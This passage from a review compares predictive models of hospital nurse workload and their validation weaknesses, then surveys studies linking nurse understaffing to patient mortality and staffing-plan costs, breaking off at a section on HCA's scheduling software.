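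*Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025) and *Nursing workload* (da Rosa, Vaz and Lucena, 2024) estimated the present workload by trying to reproduce nurses' ratings of their patients. The classifier in *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward* sorts patients by the care they receive within the same 24 hours. *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload* (McMahon, Plate and colleagues, 2025) forecast a shift's workload three days ahead, and *Nursing Workload Prediction for Upcoming Shifts* (Hasselgård, Stafseth and Kirkevold, 2024) forecast the workload of the next shift. All five studies used records of past shifts, so no hospital used these predictions to staff a ward.

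| Study | Setting | Main inputs | Target | Method | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meredith and colleagues | 44 wards of an English hospital trust, 2017–2020 | Age, sex, diagnoses, ward transfers, vital signs on admission | Staff required, from nurses' ratings | Regression that allows curved relationships | Present |
| da Rosa and colleagues | 12 units of a Brazilian hospital, 2015–2019 | Planned care, nursing diagnoses, prescriptions, length of stay | Nurses' ratings, in four classes | Random forest (many decision trees combined) | Present |
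| *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward* | One ward in Chengdu, China, 2019–2020 | Level of surgery, self-care ability, severity of illness | Recorded activities multiplied by standard times | Decision tree | Same 24 hours |
| McMahon and colleagues | 8 wards of a Zurich hospital, 2017–2021 | Past workload, patient numbers, drugs, planned operations | Minutes of recorded care | Lasso regression (a linear formula that drops weak inputs) | 72 hours |
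| Hasselgård and colleagues | A 19-bed postoperative and intensive care unit in Oslo, 2016 | Workload score on the current shift | Nurses' scores for the care they gave | Linear regression | Next shift |

### Estimating the present workload

Meredith and colleagues wanted to spare nurses the routine task of rating patients for the Safer Nursing Care Tool, the most widely used staffing tool in England. The tool is a patient classification system. In the version they studied, level 0 covers stable patients, 1a the acutely ill, 1b stable patients who depend heavily on nurses, 2 unstable patients who need specialised care, and 3 those who need support for several organs. Each level has a multiplier, the number of whole-time equivalents (WTE, or full-time posts) that a hospital must employ to look after one such patient around the clock. The multipliers of all the patients add up to the ward's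 required staffing. Hospitals originally rated patients in audits twice a year, but many now do so up to three times a day. On a 30-bed ward, three rounds of ratings can take a senior nurse half an hour a day, plus the time to enter the data.

The model estimates the ward's requirement without the ratings. Its inputs are ward averages, such as the patients' mean age, the share with kidney disease and the mean early warning score on admission, which nurses calculate from vital signs. The researchers set aside a random quarter of the ward assessments, 11,592 from 42 wards, to test the model. In these assessments, the requirement calculated with the tool averaged 1.64 WTE per patient. The model's average error was 0.078 WTE per patient, or 4.9 per cent, and 95 per cent of its errors were within 0.21 WTE per patient.

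On a ward with 28 patients, the average error is 2.2 whole-time equivalent (WTE) posts and the 95 per cent limit is 5.9. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.5 people working 37.5 hours each. The tool's 22 per cent allowance for holidays, study and sickness raises this to about 5.5 WTE (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020, *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements*). So the average error is about 0.4 of a person on duty and the limit is about one person, on a ward that needs roughly eight nurses and nursing assistants at a time. If staff assess the ward three times a day, an error beyond the limit will happen about once a week.

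Whether that is accurate enough depends on how the predictions are used. Meredith and colleagues point out that one widely used staffing system accepts anything within 15 per cent of measured demand, and 95 per cent of their prediction errors were within 14 per cent. On the 28-bed ward, though, 15 per cent is more than one member of staff.

The test was also easier than ordinary use would be. For two wards, more than a third of the predictions fell outside the limits. The model overestimated workload in the private patient unit, perhaps because its patients were fitter and had come for planned operations, and underestimated it in the surgical high-care unit. The researchers removed both wards and rebuilt the model, so the 4.9 per cent covers only the remaining wards.

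Splitting the assessments at random into training and test data also made the model look more accurate. Half of the patients stayed longer than 4.4 days, and staff could assess a ward several times a day, so Tuesday afternoon's assessment could be in the test data while Tuesday morning's, covering mostly the same patients, was in the training data. The test shows how well the model fills gaps within a period covered by its training data, but not how well it would predict workload the following year.

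Some of the model's accuracy may come from recognising the type of ward. The most useful input was whether the ward was an admission unit, for which the tool has higher multipliers. The share of male patients also mattered a good deal, and Meredith and colleagues suspect that this reflects single-sex gynaecology and urology wards. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in WTE per patient, so its typical error was about 40 per cent smaller than the error from always predicting the hospital average. A hospital already knows which of its wards usually have heavy workloads, so comparing the model with each ward's own average would be a harder test.

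To use the model live, a hospital would need the input data in time. Clerks often code diagnoses well after admission, although most of the diagnoses in the model are long-standing conditions that may already be in the patient's notes. Meredith and colleagues cite a survey in which 32 of 132 English acute trusts had electronic records from both nurses and doctors. Their data also contained no vital signs after admission, so if a patient deteriorated on the third day, the model's inputs were much the same as on the second.

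The model works with ward averages, so a charge nurse can't use it to identify which patient needs the most care. Da Rosa and colleagues' program, by contrast, classifies individual patients. It reproduces the Perroca system, in which nurses score nine areas of care from 1 to 4 and place the patient in one of four classes. The program's class matched the nurses' for 72 per cent of assessments. Nurses had put 51 per cent in a single class, so assigning every patient to that class would have matched them about half the time. The study left out assessments from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, so the result doesn't cover new arrivals, who create a lot of work.

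Errors in the workload predicted for individual patients can cancel out in the ward's total, so a model can be accurate enough to set the number of nurses on a ward but not to decide which nurse should care for which patient.

### Forecasting a later shift

Nurses in the Oslo unit rated every patient with the Nursing Activities Score, which covers 23 activities. A score of 100 points represents one nurse's work for a whole shift. Hasselgård and colleagues added up the scores for each shift over 182 days. The night shift's total explained 55 per cent of the variation in the following day shift's total, and the day shift's total explained 67 per cent of the variation in the evening shift's.

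When Hasselgård and colleagues added the number of patients on the later shift, the figures rose to 81 and 70 per cent. They knew that number only because the shift was over, and they acknowledge that a manager would have to use an expected number instead. The difference matters in a unit like this one, which averaged 6.6 patients at night and 13.9 during the day, so more than half of the day's patients weren't there yet when the night nurses filled in their scores. The researchers also tested their equations on the same days they had used to fit them, and they don't convert the unexplained variation into a number of nurses.

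McMahon and colleagues attempted a harder task, forecasting the minutes of care per ward and shift at University Hospital Zürich. Nurses there document their work in a system called LEP, which gives each activity a standard time. They can change most of these times if the work took longer or shorter. The researchers calculated the minutes of care from about 11.2 million documented activities. They fitted their models to the years 2017 to 2020 and forecast each shift of 2021 from the data available 72 hours earlier. This is a fairer test than a random split because every prediction is for a period after the training data.

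The best model's predictions were off by an average of 259 minutes a shift, or 21 per cent. Assuming that the workload in three days would equal today's on the same type of shift gave an average error of 345 minutes, or 28 per cent. The model's error was therefore 25 per cent smaller, but the assumption is easy to improve on because any unusual workload today becomes the prediction for three days later.

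A ward's past average for that type of shift is a harder baseline to beat. McMahon and colleagues publish the mean and standard deviation of the workload for each ward and type of shift. If workloads follow a bell curve, always predicting the mean would miss by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or roughly 264 minutes across the eight wards. The model's error of 259 minutes is only slightly smaller. The comparison is rough, because the standard deviations cover all five years and the model's errors only one. But it fits with the researchers' finding that the model relied most on the past averages for the type of shift and for the ward, which they tested by scrambling the inputs one at a time. Two more flexible methods did slightly worse overall, which suggests that a more complex formula wouldn't help much without better data.

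The model was especially weak at warning of busy shifts. McMahon and colleagues counted a rise of at least six hours of care, about one nurse's work, as an increase. The model predicted 403 of the 1,646 increases in 2021, or 24.5 per cent. When it missed an increase, it almost always predicted little change rather than a fall. When it did predict an increase, it was right 75 per cent of the time. A manager could reasonably act on a warning, but couldn't assume that a shift without one would be quiet. Across all three outcomes (rise, fall or little change), the model was right for 69 per cent of shifts, compared with 62 per cent for always predicting little change.

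Patient turnover explains much of the difficulty in predicting workload. The share of patients still on the same ward after 72 hours ranged from 27 to 65 per cent across wards. The model's inputs included the number of upcoming operations for current patients, but not a list of planned arrivals and departures, which McMahon and colleagues suggest adding.

The 21 per cent error in Zurich and the 4.9 per cent error in England differ in what they measure as well as in time horizon. Meredith and colleagues predicted staff per patient for a known number of patients. McMahon and colleagues predicted the ward's total workload, so their error also includes any mistake in predicting the number of patients.

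None of these studies forecast four to six weeks ahead, when managers write the roster. That far ahead, a hospital mostly relies on averages, which are less certain than they look. The Safer Nursing Care Tool's handbook recommends at least 20 days of ratings to decide how many staff a ward should employ. Griffiths and colleagues tested this with a year of ratings from 81 wards in four English hospitals. With 20 days of data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the staff required was 2.9 WTE wide on average. It narrowed to 2.1 WTE with 40 days and 1.0 with 180.

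Automated estimates could help because a program can rate a ward's workload every day at little extra cost. Random daily errors would largely cancel out over 180 days, even if any one of them would cause problems on the night. But if a program always underestimated the workload of a surgical high-care unit, averaging a year of data would not remove the error.

### What the models learn

Researchers can't directly measure how much care a patient needed, so they train models to predict a substitute, usually a nurse's rating or the care that staff recorded. A model's published error is the difference between its predictions and this substitute. If the substitute is wrong, a model with a very small published error can still give the ward the wrong number of nurses.

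Nurses sometimes rate the same patient differently. *The association between 12-hour shifts and nurses-in-charge's perceptions of missed care* (Saville, Dall'Ora and Griffiths, 2020) reports a pilot in which an expert and 15 trained nurses independently rated 847 patients with the Safer Nursing Care Tool. They agreed on 89 per cent of patients, which would mean different ratings for about three patients on a 28-bed ward. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71. The resulting staffing estimates differed by only 1.9 per cent on average. Ratings made on a busy shift may be less consistent than those in the pilot.

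Random disagreement of this kind does limited damage, because a model trained on thousands of ratings learns something close to their average. Consistent inflation is worse. A ward may get more staff if it rates its patients as more dependent than they are, and Meredith and colleagues suspect such inflation in their data, where 59 per cent of ratings on general and high-care wards were level 1b. They also suggest that the share could be high because dependent patients stay longer and so get more ratings.

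Suppose nurses rate three of a ward's 28 patients one level too high, and each error adds 0.7 WTE. The ward's requirement is then 2.1 WTE too high, about as much as the English model's average error. If this happens on every ward, the model learns to predict the inflated requirement, and its predictions count as correct when tested against similarly inflated ratings. Meredith and colleagues argue that an automated system would be objective and reduce bias. Automation would make it harder for a ward to inflate today's rating, but the inflation in the old ratings would remain in the model.

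The multipliers are also open to question. Griffiths and colleagues asked the nurse in charge of each shift whether there had been enough staff to provide good care. For every hour of registered nurse time per patient day below the tool's requirement, the odds of a yes fell by 11 per cent, so the tool measures something that nurses recognise as workload. If its recommended level were sufficient, extra staff above that level should have made little difference to the answers, but the researchers found no such threshold. The odds of a yes were also 46 per cent lower on surgical wards than on medical or mixed wards with the same shortfall, perhaps because escorting patients to and from theatre takes time that the ratings don't include. The nurses who judged the staffing had also rated the patients, so the two measures weren't fully independent.

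Different tools can produce very different workload estimates for the same patients. Griffiths and colleagues cite a case in which a new system's estimate for low-acuity wards was double the old system's. A prediction error of 5 per cent is small compared with that difference.

Models trained on recorded care underestimate the need on wards that were short of nurses. McMahon and colleagues say that their models predict recorded workload, not the workload required. They list high workload and lack of time among the reasons records are incomplete, and these gaps could start the charting loop described earlier. They also had no data on how many nurses worked each shift, so the model couldn't distinguish a quiet shift from one on which too few nurses did only the essentials. They suggest building models that predict workload under different staffing levels.

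The Chengdu classifier shows how recording rules can leave nursing work out of a prediction. The hospital's records showed zero nursing hours on the day a patient went home, and the researchers excluded those days as abnormal. Discharge does take nursing time, for example to teach a patient to inject insulin, but the classifier has no estimate for it, so a hospital would have to add one by hand.

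### Rare, heavy patients

Meredith and colleagues' model tends to underestimate the workload of wards where it is high, most of all in the surgical high-care and renal transplant units. Meredith and colleagues advise applying professional judgement when the estimate is above 1.75 WTE per patient or the ward has high-care beds. Da Rosa and colleagues' program identified only 46 per cent of the patients whom nurses had placed in the most demanding class. Of the patients the program placed in that class, nurses had also placed 46 per cent there. In Chengdu, the nursing time observed in the later check was within the predicted range for 97 per cent of patients in the lightest category but for 74 per cent in the heaviest surgical one, a figure based on just 19 patients.

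Part of the reason is that heavy patients are uncommon, so a model has few examples to learn from. Another is how models handle missing information. Suppose two 28-bed wards look identical in the records, but one needs 1.5 WTE per patient and the other 2.1. A program that minimises its squared error will predict 1.8 for both. If the wards are staffed to that prediction, the heavy ward is short by 8.4 WTE, or about one and a half people on duty, and the light ward has the same number to spare. The average error is zero, but a shortage usually does more harm than an equal surplus.

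Better inputs would improve the predictions more than a different formula would. A model that received vital signs throughout the stay and the severity of each operation could tell some of these wards apart. It would probably still miss a patient who is pulling out his drips, unless someone had charted it.

### Other hospitals and later years

None of the five teams tested its model at another hospital. Models for other clinical tasks, such as predicting which patients will deteriorate, have often lost accuracy when moved to a new hospital, where patients and recording habits differ. It is reasonable to expect the same of workload models, but this is still an inference.

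There is some indirect evidence from nursing. In three of the four hospitals that Griffiths and colleagues studied, average staffing was close to the Safer Nursing Care Tool's requirement. The fourth, a specialist cancer hospital with many small wards, had 10.5 hours of nursing per patient day, while the tool required 7. A program that copied the tool perfectly would recommend that this hospital cut a third of its nursing hours. The hospital may have had more staff than it needed, or the tool may fit some wards better than others, a possibility that Griffiths and colleagues raise. They note that the apparent surpluses were mostly on small specialist wards with more single rooms.

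The Chengdu study has direct evidence of how accuracy changes over time, though it is hard to interpret. For patients on the day of surgery or the day after, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on the original records from 2019 and 2020 to 75.3 per cent on patients admitted between December 2022 and March 2023. The later group included 93 surgical patients, so chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall. For patients on other days, accuracy barely changed, from 94.4 to 92.4 per cent.

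Surgery or the patients may have changed between the studies, but the method of measuring hours had also changed. The original hours came from multiplying recorded activities by standard times, while observers in the later study followed nurses with stopwatches. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the difference between the care recorded and the care nurses actually gave. The researchers then used the later patients to revise the hours for each category, so the final version still needs to be tested on new patients.

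The measure of workload that a model predicts can change. NHS England's *Safer nursing care tool* states that the version for adult wards was updated in 2023 and that earlier versions are no longer valid. According to the Shelford Group, the group of English teaching hospitals whose chief nurses developed the tool, the new version has revised level descriptions and multipliers, a separate section for wards with single rooms, and levels for patients who need one or two staff to themselves. CHFT, an English hospital trust, switched its three daily ratings to the new categories on 1 April 2024. Meredith and colleagues trained their model on ratings from 2017 to 2020, so it predicts staffing requirements as measured by a version that is no longer valid. To use the method now, a hospital would have to collect new ratings and refit the model.

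The change also shows why a model can't be left unchanged for years. In the study by Allen and colleagues, the figures missed one-to-one care on the ward that wrongly showed as green. The new tool has a level for this care, but a model trained on the old ratings has no data on that level. Smaller, unannounced local changes could do similar harm. If the share of men in the English model does stand for single-sex wards, turning a men's urology ward into a mixed surgical ward would change the prediction for reasons unrelated to patients' needs.

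Most of the data exclude the pandemic, which would have been a severe test of the predictions. Meredith and colleagues' records end in February 2020, and da Rosa and colleagues stopped at 2019 because the hospital changed how it delivered care during the pandemic. McMahon and colleagues tested their model on data from 2021, but they warn that it may already be out of date and would need regular retraining.

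### Unequal error between groups of patients

A model with a small average error can still be consistently wrong about some patients. The studies break errors down by ward or care level, but not by patients' ethnicity, language or disability. Errors differ considerably between wards. In Zurich, the average was about 19 per cent on a neurosurgery ward with 19 patients and 26 per cent on another with ten, where one unexpected patient makes more difference.

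In other areas of medicine, models trained on past treatment or spending have underestimated the needs of groups of patients who had less access to care. The same could happen with nursing records. Suppose two patients each need three hours of care a shift. The first rings the bell, explains what is wrong and gets three hours. The second shares no language with the nurses, asks for less and gets two and a half. A model trained on recorded care will predict three hours for patients like the first and two and a half for patients like the second. Both predictions will match the records, so testing the model against those records won't reveal that it underestimates the second patient's needs.

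Comparing errors between groups in the same records would therefore not reveal whether a model underestimates what some patients need. Researchers would have to assess need separately, for instance by having experienced nurses judge a sample of patients from each group without seeing the model's prediction or the charted hours. Comparing errors would still be worth doing because it could reveal other faults, such as missing data for one group.

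## What happens to patients when staffing falls below need

Forecast errors of the size described above can leave a ward one nurse short. In *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011) studied what such a shortage means for patients, using records of 197,961 admissions to 43 units of a large American teaching hospital from 2003 to 2006. A commercial patient classification system set a target for registered-nurse hours on each eight-hour shift. The researchers classed a shift as below target if nurses worked at least eight hours less than that, the equivalent of one nurse missing for the whole shift. They counted how many of these shifts each patient had been through.

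A patient's risk of dying was 2 per cent higher for each below-target shift (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 3 per cent). Among patients who never entered intensive care, the risk was 12 per cent higher for each below-target shift in the first five days (8 to 16 per cent).

Two per cent is a small increase, but about 16 per cent of all shifts were below target, and 35 per cent of patients went through three or more of these shifts in their first 30 days. If the shortages caused the extra deaths, three below-target shifts would raise a patient's risk of death from the hospital's average of 1.9 per cent to about 2.0 per cent, or roughly one more death for every 860 patients.

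This hospital was better staffed than those figures might suggest. Its nurses together worked an average of 57.3 hours per shift against a target of 58.9, so a manager who looked only at the averages would have seen almost no shortage. Its death rate was also 39 per cent below the rate predicted from its patients' diagnoses.

Nurses could reassess patients during a shift, and Needleman and colleagues compared staffing with the last target of each shift. A ward that had staffed exactly to its forecast could therefore still count as short if its patients turned out to need more care. The eight-hour cut-off also represented a proportionally larger shortage at night. On a general ward, eight hours was 14 per cent of the average target during the day but 26 per cent at night.

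### Patients who come and go during a shift

Needleman and colleagues also measured patient turnover, the number of admissions, transfers and discharges relative to the number of patients on the unit. They classed a shift as high-turnover if its rate was at least one standard deviation above the unit's daytime average. About 15 per cent of day shifts and 0.2 per cent of night shifts met that definition. Each high-turnover shift was associated with a 4 per cent higher risk of death (2 to 6 per cent), twice the increase for a below-target shift.

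A forecast based on a headcount at one hour misses most of this work. The invented ward at the start had 19 patients, with three about to leave and four about to arrive, which gave a forecast of 20. A ward where the same 20 patients stay all day would have the same forecast. But if a discharge takes an hour of a nurse's time and an admission an hour and a half, the first ward has nine more hours of work, nearly a full shift for one nurse. A patient who arrives at ten in the morning and moves to another ward at five may not appear in the morning or evening count, although someone had to assess him, start his treatment and hand him over. The standard hours for each care level may include an allowance for an average number of arrivals and departures, but that allowance is too small on an unusually busy day.

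This extra work falls mainly on registered nurses. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* also links high patient turnover to deaths, and explains that registered nurses are responsible for assessing new patients and planning their care. Nursing assistants can take over some tasks on a full ward but can't do much of this work. The study warns that measures based on patient numbers alone will underestimate registered nurses' work, particularly as hospital stays get shorter.

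Needleman and colleagues noted that staffing projections rarely include turnover at all, and suggested adjusting both the target and the actual staffing for it.

However, the link between turnover and deaths is less certain than the link between short staffing and deaths. When the researchers counted only the six shifts before each point in a patient's stay, about two days, the risk of death was still 5 per cent higher for each below-target shift (2 to 7 per cent). They detected no increase for high turnover (2 per cent lower, with an interval from 7 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher). If busy shifts harm patients by distracting their nurses, some of the harm should appear within two days. The harm may take longer to appear, or turnover may partly reflect something else, such as the kind of patient who arrives on a busy day.

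### Newer and larger studies

Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, followed 626,313 admissions to 185 units in four English hospital trusts. They had no consistent measure of how many nurses each ward needed, so they counted a day as understaffed if the ward provided fewer nursing hours per patient than its own average. Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, also compared staffing on 82 Japanese wards with each ward's own annual median. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* instead measures staffing against the hours patients needed. Patients in its eight Catalan hospitals needed an average of 4.5 nursing hours a day, and the hospitals had 2.6 available.

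| Study | Admissions or patients | What counted as too few nurses | Difference in deaths (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman and colleagues | 197,961 | Eight or more hours below the shift's target | 2% higher risk per shift (1 to 3) |
| Saville and colleagues | 626,313 | Registered-nurse hours below the ward's average | 8% higher risk per day in the first five days (7 to 9) |
| Morioka and colleagues | 77,289 | Average during the stay below the ward's median | 22% higher odds (11 to 34) |
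| *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* | 183,085 | Less than 90% of required hours | 59% lower risk with more than 90% (55 to 63) |

The percentages are for different amounts of exposure (one shift, one day or a whole stay), so the larger ones don't necessarily mean that short staffing was more dangerous in those hospitals.

The English study also covered nursing support staff, who have less training. A day with too few of them was associated with a 7 per cent higher risk of death (6 to 8 per cent). Replacing missing nurses with agency staff was better than leaving the gap, but the researchers estimated that it saved 62 per cent fewer lives than replacing them with permanent staff would.

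Morioka and colleagues analysed day shifts separately from evening and night shifts, which they combined. Patients who had too few nurses during the day had 20 per cent higher odds of dying (10 to 32 per cent), while the difference for evenings and nights was 4 per cent and could easily be due to chance. They suggest that nurses are more likely to notice a deteriorating patient early when enough of them are on duty during the day, and that most discharge planning happens in those hours. By contrast, in an earlier Swiss study that they cite, short staffing in the evening went with 31 per cent higher odds of death, and short staffing in the morning with 27 per cent lower odds. The two studies measured staffing differently, but together they give hospitals little basis for protecting one shift at the expense of another.

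Finnish hospitals can test directly whether a staffing tool's target matters. In their RAFAELA system, nurses rate patients' needs, and the hospital divides the total by the number of nurses. It then compares this workload with an optimal level, derived from days when nurses judged the staffing to be right. Researchers analysed 732 monthly records of workload and deaths from 34 units in two Finnish hospitals. The death rate in months when the average workload was above the optimal level was 13 times the rate in months when it was below (2.9 to 58.9 times). Even in months at the optimal level, the death rate was 4.8 times the rate in months below it (1.6 to 14.7 times).

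A thirteenfold difference is far too large to attribute to staffing alone. Sicker patients need more care and are more likely to die, so a month with many of them will have a high workload and many deaths even if nurses do everything right. The wide interval also shows how uncertain the estimate is. The evidence on safety incidents is less consistent. Across 13 Finnish surgical wards with 1,861 reported incidents, researchers found no overall correlation between workload per nurse and incidents, though they found a correlation in three of the wards. Incident reports are hard to rely on here because an overworked nurse may not have time to file one.

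### How a shortage could lead to a death

Low staffing most likely harms patients through missed care, meaning necessary nursing care that nurses leave undone or do late. Suppose a patient's blood pressure check is due at two o'clock, but his nurse is busy with an admission and gets to him at five. If he began bleeding internally at one, the doctor hears about it three hours late. Another patient may go home without learning how to take her new tablets and be back in hospital within a week.

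Earlier research supports both parts of this explanation. Saville, Monks and colleagues (2020), in *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing*, cite a review that found 14 studies linking low staffing to omitted care, including observing patients, responding to deterioration and talking with patients. They also point to growing evidence that such omissions harm patients. Morioka and colleagues write that missed care probably explains their own results, including the readmissions, which they connect with poor preparation for discharge.

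The large studies in the table recorded staffing and deaths but not the care that nurses missed, so they can't show how many of the extra deaths came from late observations rather than, say, a shortage of doctors on the same day. Missed care is also hard to find in hospital records because a task nobody did usually leaves no entry. These missing entries could also distort a forecast based on charted care.

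### A small core staff or a large one

Hospitals can respond to changing need by employing a small core staff and calling in others when necessary, or by scheduling enough nurses for most busy days. Saville and colleagues compared these approaches in a simulation based on a year of data from 81 wards in four English hospitals. They set each ward's core staff at 80 per cent of its average need, at the average, or at the 90th percentile. Each simulated shift began with the core staff minus anyone off sick. If a ward was short, the program first moved nurses from overstaffed wards, then tried the hospital's own temporary staff and finally an agency.

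The table shows how often patients were on a ward that was still more than 15 per cent short after these steps. In the realistic case, the chance of finding a temporary nurse or assistant ranged from 5 to 45 per cent, depending on the time of day and the type of staff.

| Core staff | Short, realistic supply | Cost per patient-day | Short, unlimited supply | Cost per patient-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
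| 80% of average need | 65% | £120 | 17% | £145 |
| Average need | 32% | £135 | 8% | £147 |
| 90th percentile | 21% | £142 | 4% | £152 |

The small core staff is cheapest mainly because so many shifts go unfilled. If the hospital can always find temporary staff, the saving compared with the average plan falls from £15 to £2 per patient-day. Hu and colleagues' simulated emergency department saved more with a small base team, but in that simulation, too, the hospital could always get the nurses it requested.

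Nurses moved between wards worked less than 1 per cent of all hours in every plan, because wards rarely had nurses to spare, especially when the core staff was small. Even the largest core staff, set at the 90th percentile of past need, left patients short of nurses on 21 per cent of shifts, about twice the 10 per cent that percentile implies. The percentile doesn't account for sickness, one-to-one care, rounding staff numbers to whole people or the lower productivity of temporary staff, all of which add to shortages.

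*Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021) extended the simulation to deaths and length of stay, using three of the four hospitals. With a realistic supply of temporary staff, the small core staff cut staffing costs by 10.8 per cent compared with the average plan but raised deaths by 8.3 per cent, or one more death for every 361 patients admitted. The large core staff cost 5.5 per cent more than the average plan and reduced deaths by 4.5 per cent, or one fewer death for every 665 patients.

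Shorter patient stays offset part of the cost of extra nurses. After subtracting the value of the bed days saved, Griffiths and colleagues estimated that moving from a small core staff to an average one cost £13,117 per life saved, and moving from an average to a large one cost £8,653. With unlimited temporary staff, these estimates fell to £4,520 and £3,693 because the staffing plans then differed less in cost.

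The simulation calculates these deaths by counting how often wards are short of nurses and applying an estimate of the resulting risk from a study at one of the hospitals. If that estimate is too high, so is the number of lives saved. Using the lower end of the risk estimate's confidence interval, the cost per life saved by the large core staff rises from £8,653 to about £27,000. That would still be good value by the usual standards for medical treatment, provided short staffing causes at least some of the deaths.

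The results also depend on how safe temporary staff are. In the main analysis, Griffiths and colleagues assumed that temporary staff were as good for patients as permanent staff. With an unlimited supply of them, the increase in deaths under the small core staff fell to 1.9 per cent. When they included evidence that heavy use of temporary staff is itself harmful, the increase was 15.1 per cent. A hospital could therefore fill every predicted gap and still have more deaths than one with a larger permanent team.

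The program also drew each day's need at random, so it did not reproduce runs of busy days like those in an outbreak or a bad winter week. Saville and colleagues expect such runs to worsen shortages, because several wards would need extra nurses at once.

### Does short staffing cause the deaths?

These studies used staffing shortages that occurred in practice. They did not assign wards to high or low staffing at random, which would be hard to justify ethically, so patients on short-staffed shifts might have been more likely to die for reasons other than staffing.

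In the Japanese study, before any adjustment, 3.3 per cent of patients with low staffing died, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. But 20 per cent of the low-staffing group had arrived by ambulance, compared with 16 per cent of the others, and more of them had been unconscious on admission. Morioka and colleagues then matched 28,846 patients in the low-staffing group with similar patients from the other group. In the matched groups, 3.1 and 2.8 per cent died, so matching removed more than half of the original difference. Some of the remaining difference could be due to aspects of illness missing from the records.

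The Catalan result is particularly open to this objection. The study calculates coverage by dividing the available nursing hours by the hours patients require, so if two wards have the same number of nurses, the one with sicker patients has lower coverage. Sicker patients are also more likely to die, whatever the nurses do. The study is cross-sectional, so it compares patients at different staffing levels without following changes over time. The 59 per cent lower risk of death is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital would gain by hiring more nurses.

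Needleman and colleagues dealt with the problem better. They adjusted for each patient's age, diagnosis and 29 other conditions, for the unit, and for the target hours, so they were largely comparing shifts on which patients had similar measured needs. Leaving out the target hours hardly changed the results. However, they couldn't identify patients who had asked not to be resuscitated, and they had no data on doctors or other staff.

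Differences in how sick patients are can also hide the harm from short staffing. A good manager sends extra nurses to the ward with the sickest patients, who are more likely to die, and this makes high staffing look dangerous. This might explain why the Swiss study found fewer deaths when mornings were short-staffed, and why the most acutely ill patients in the English study were less likely to die when there were too few support staff.

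Crowding is another possible explanation, especially for the English and Japanese results. When many patients arrive at once, each gets less time not only from nurses but also from doctors, porters and radiographers. Saville and colleagues checked for the time of year and for weekends, when other staff are scarcer, and their estimates didn't change. Neither check would account for a weekday that was unusually busy for the time of year.

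The estimates for length of stay are a further reason for caution. In England, patients stayed 69 per cent longer when all of their first five days were understaffed than when none were. In the matched Japanese groups, stays were 14.6 days against 13.8, a difference of about 6 per cent. The definitions differ, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap matters for the economic case. Saville and colleagues estimate that ending the shortages would cost £2,778 in staff for each year of healthy life gained, well below their £10,000 threshold for good value, but their claim that it would save money depends on the shorter stays.

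Short staffing probably causes some deaths. The association between the two appears in several countries, persists after detailed adjustment in the better studies, and has a plausible mechanism. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the small effects in the carefully adjusted studies are more believable than the large ones reported elsewhere.

### Judging a tool by its own target

The studies mainly show that having fewer nurses than a tool's target is worse than having more, which would probably be true of many possible targets. Even if the target were 20 per cent too low, deaths could still rise when a ward fell below it, because that ward would be even shorter of nurses than wards above the target. A rise in deaths below the target is therefore not enough to show that the target is right.

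RAFAELA's optimal level comes from nurses' own opinions. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a review of the field, found that researchers had mostly tested such tools against professional judgement. When a tool's target comes from nurses' opinions, its agreement with their judgement is partly a result of how the target was set. Deaths are a more independent test because nobody used them to set the target. In the Finnish hospitals, deaths were much rarer below the optimal workload than at it, so the target doesn't seem to mark the point at which patients become safe. Griffiths and colleagues cite other work on Finnish hospitals, by Fagerström, Kinnunen and Saarela, as part of the evidence that care continues to improve when staffing rises above current targets.

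A ward's own average has a different weakness as a target. A ward that is always two nurses short has a low average, and half of its days may count as well staffed. If it hired enough nurses to bring every day up to that average, the average would rise and some days would fall below it again. Morioka and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make chronic understaffing look normal. In the English study, the effects of registered nurse staffing were larger when the threshold was set above the average, which again suggests that average staffing wasn't enough.

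Researchers could test how well a tool measures need by calculating its targets and another tool's for the same shifts, then checking shortfalls from which tool's targets better predict deaths. None of the studies in this section did this.

### Enough nurses, badly divided

Needleman and colleagues gave every patient on a unit the same staffing figure for a given shift, and the English and Japanese studies also measured staffing by ward. None of these studies recorded which nurse had which patients, so all of them would have counted Ann and Ben's ward as adequately staffed on the shift when Ann had more work than she could do.

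So none of these studies isolates the harm from assigning patients badly when a ward has enough nurses. It is reasonable to expect some harm, because missed care depends on whether a patient's own nurse has time. But a colleague with time to spare can answer a bell or give a drug, which is much harder when the whole ward is short of nurses. The 2 per cent increase in risk for a below-target shift therefore can't simply be applied to the patients of one overloaded nurse.

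To measure how understaffing affects patients, a study would need to know which patients each nurse had on each shift and how much care each patient was estimated to need. Researchers could then compare an overloaded nurse's patients with a colleague's patients on the same ward at the same time, which would rule out differences between wards and most effects of crowding. They would still have to account for how charge nurses assign patients. If the sickest patients go to the most capable nurses, the heaviest assignments may have good results because of the nurses' skill rather than the workload.

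## Scheduling at HCA and patient assignment at UCSF

HCA Healthcare, a for-profit American company with about 190 hospitals, uses a program called Timpani to write nurses' schedules. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) uses a different program to suggest which nurse should take which patient in its infusion centres, where outpatients receive cancer treatment and other drugs through a drip. Both organisations say that staff can overrule the software, but some nurses at HCA dispute this. Nobody independent of the two organisations seems to have published a before-and-after study of either system, so most of the evidence comes from employers, vendors and a union.

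### How Timpani builds a schedule

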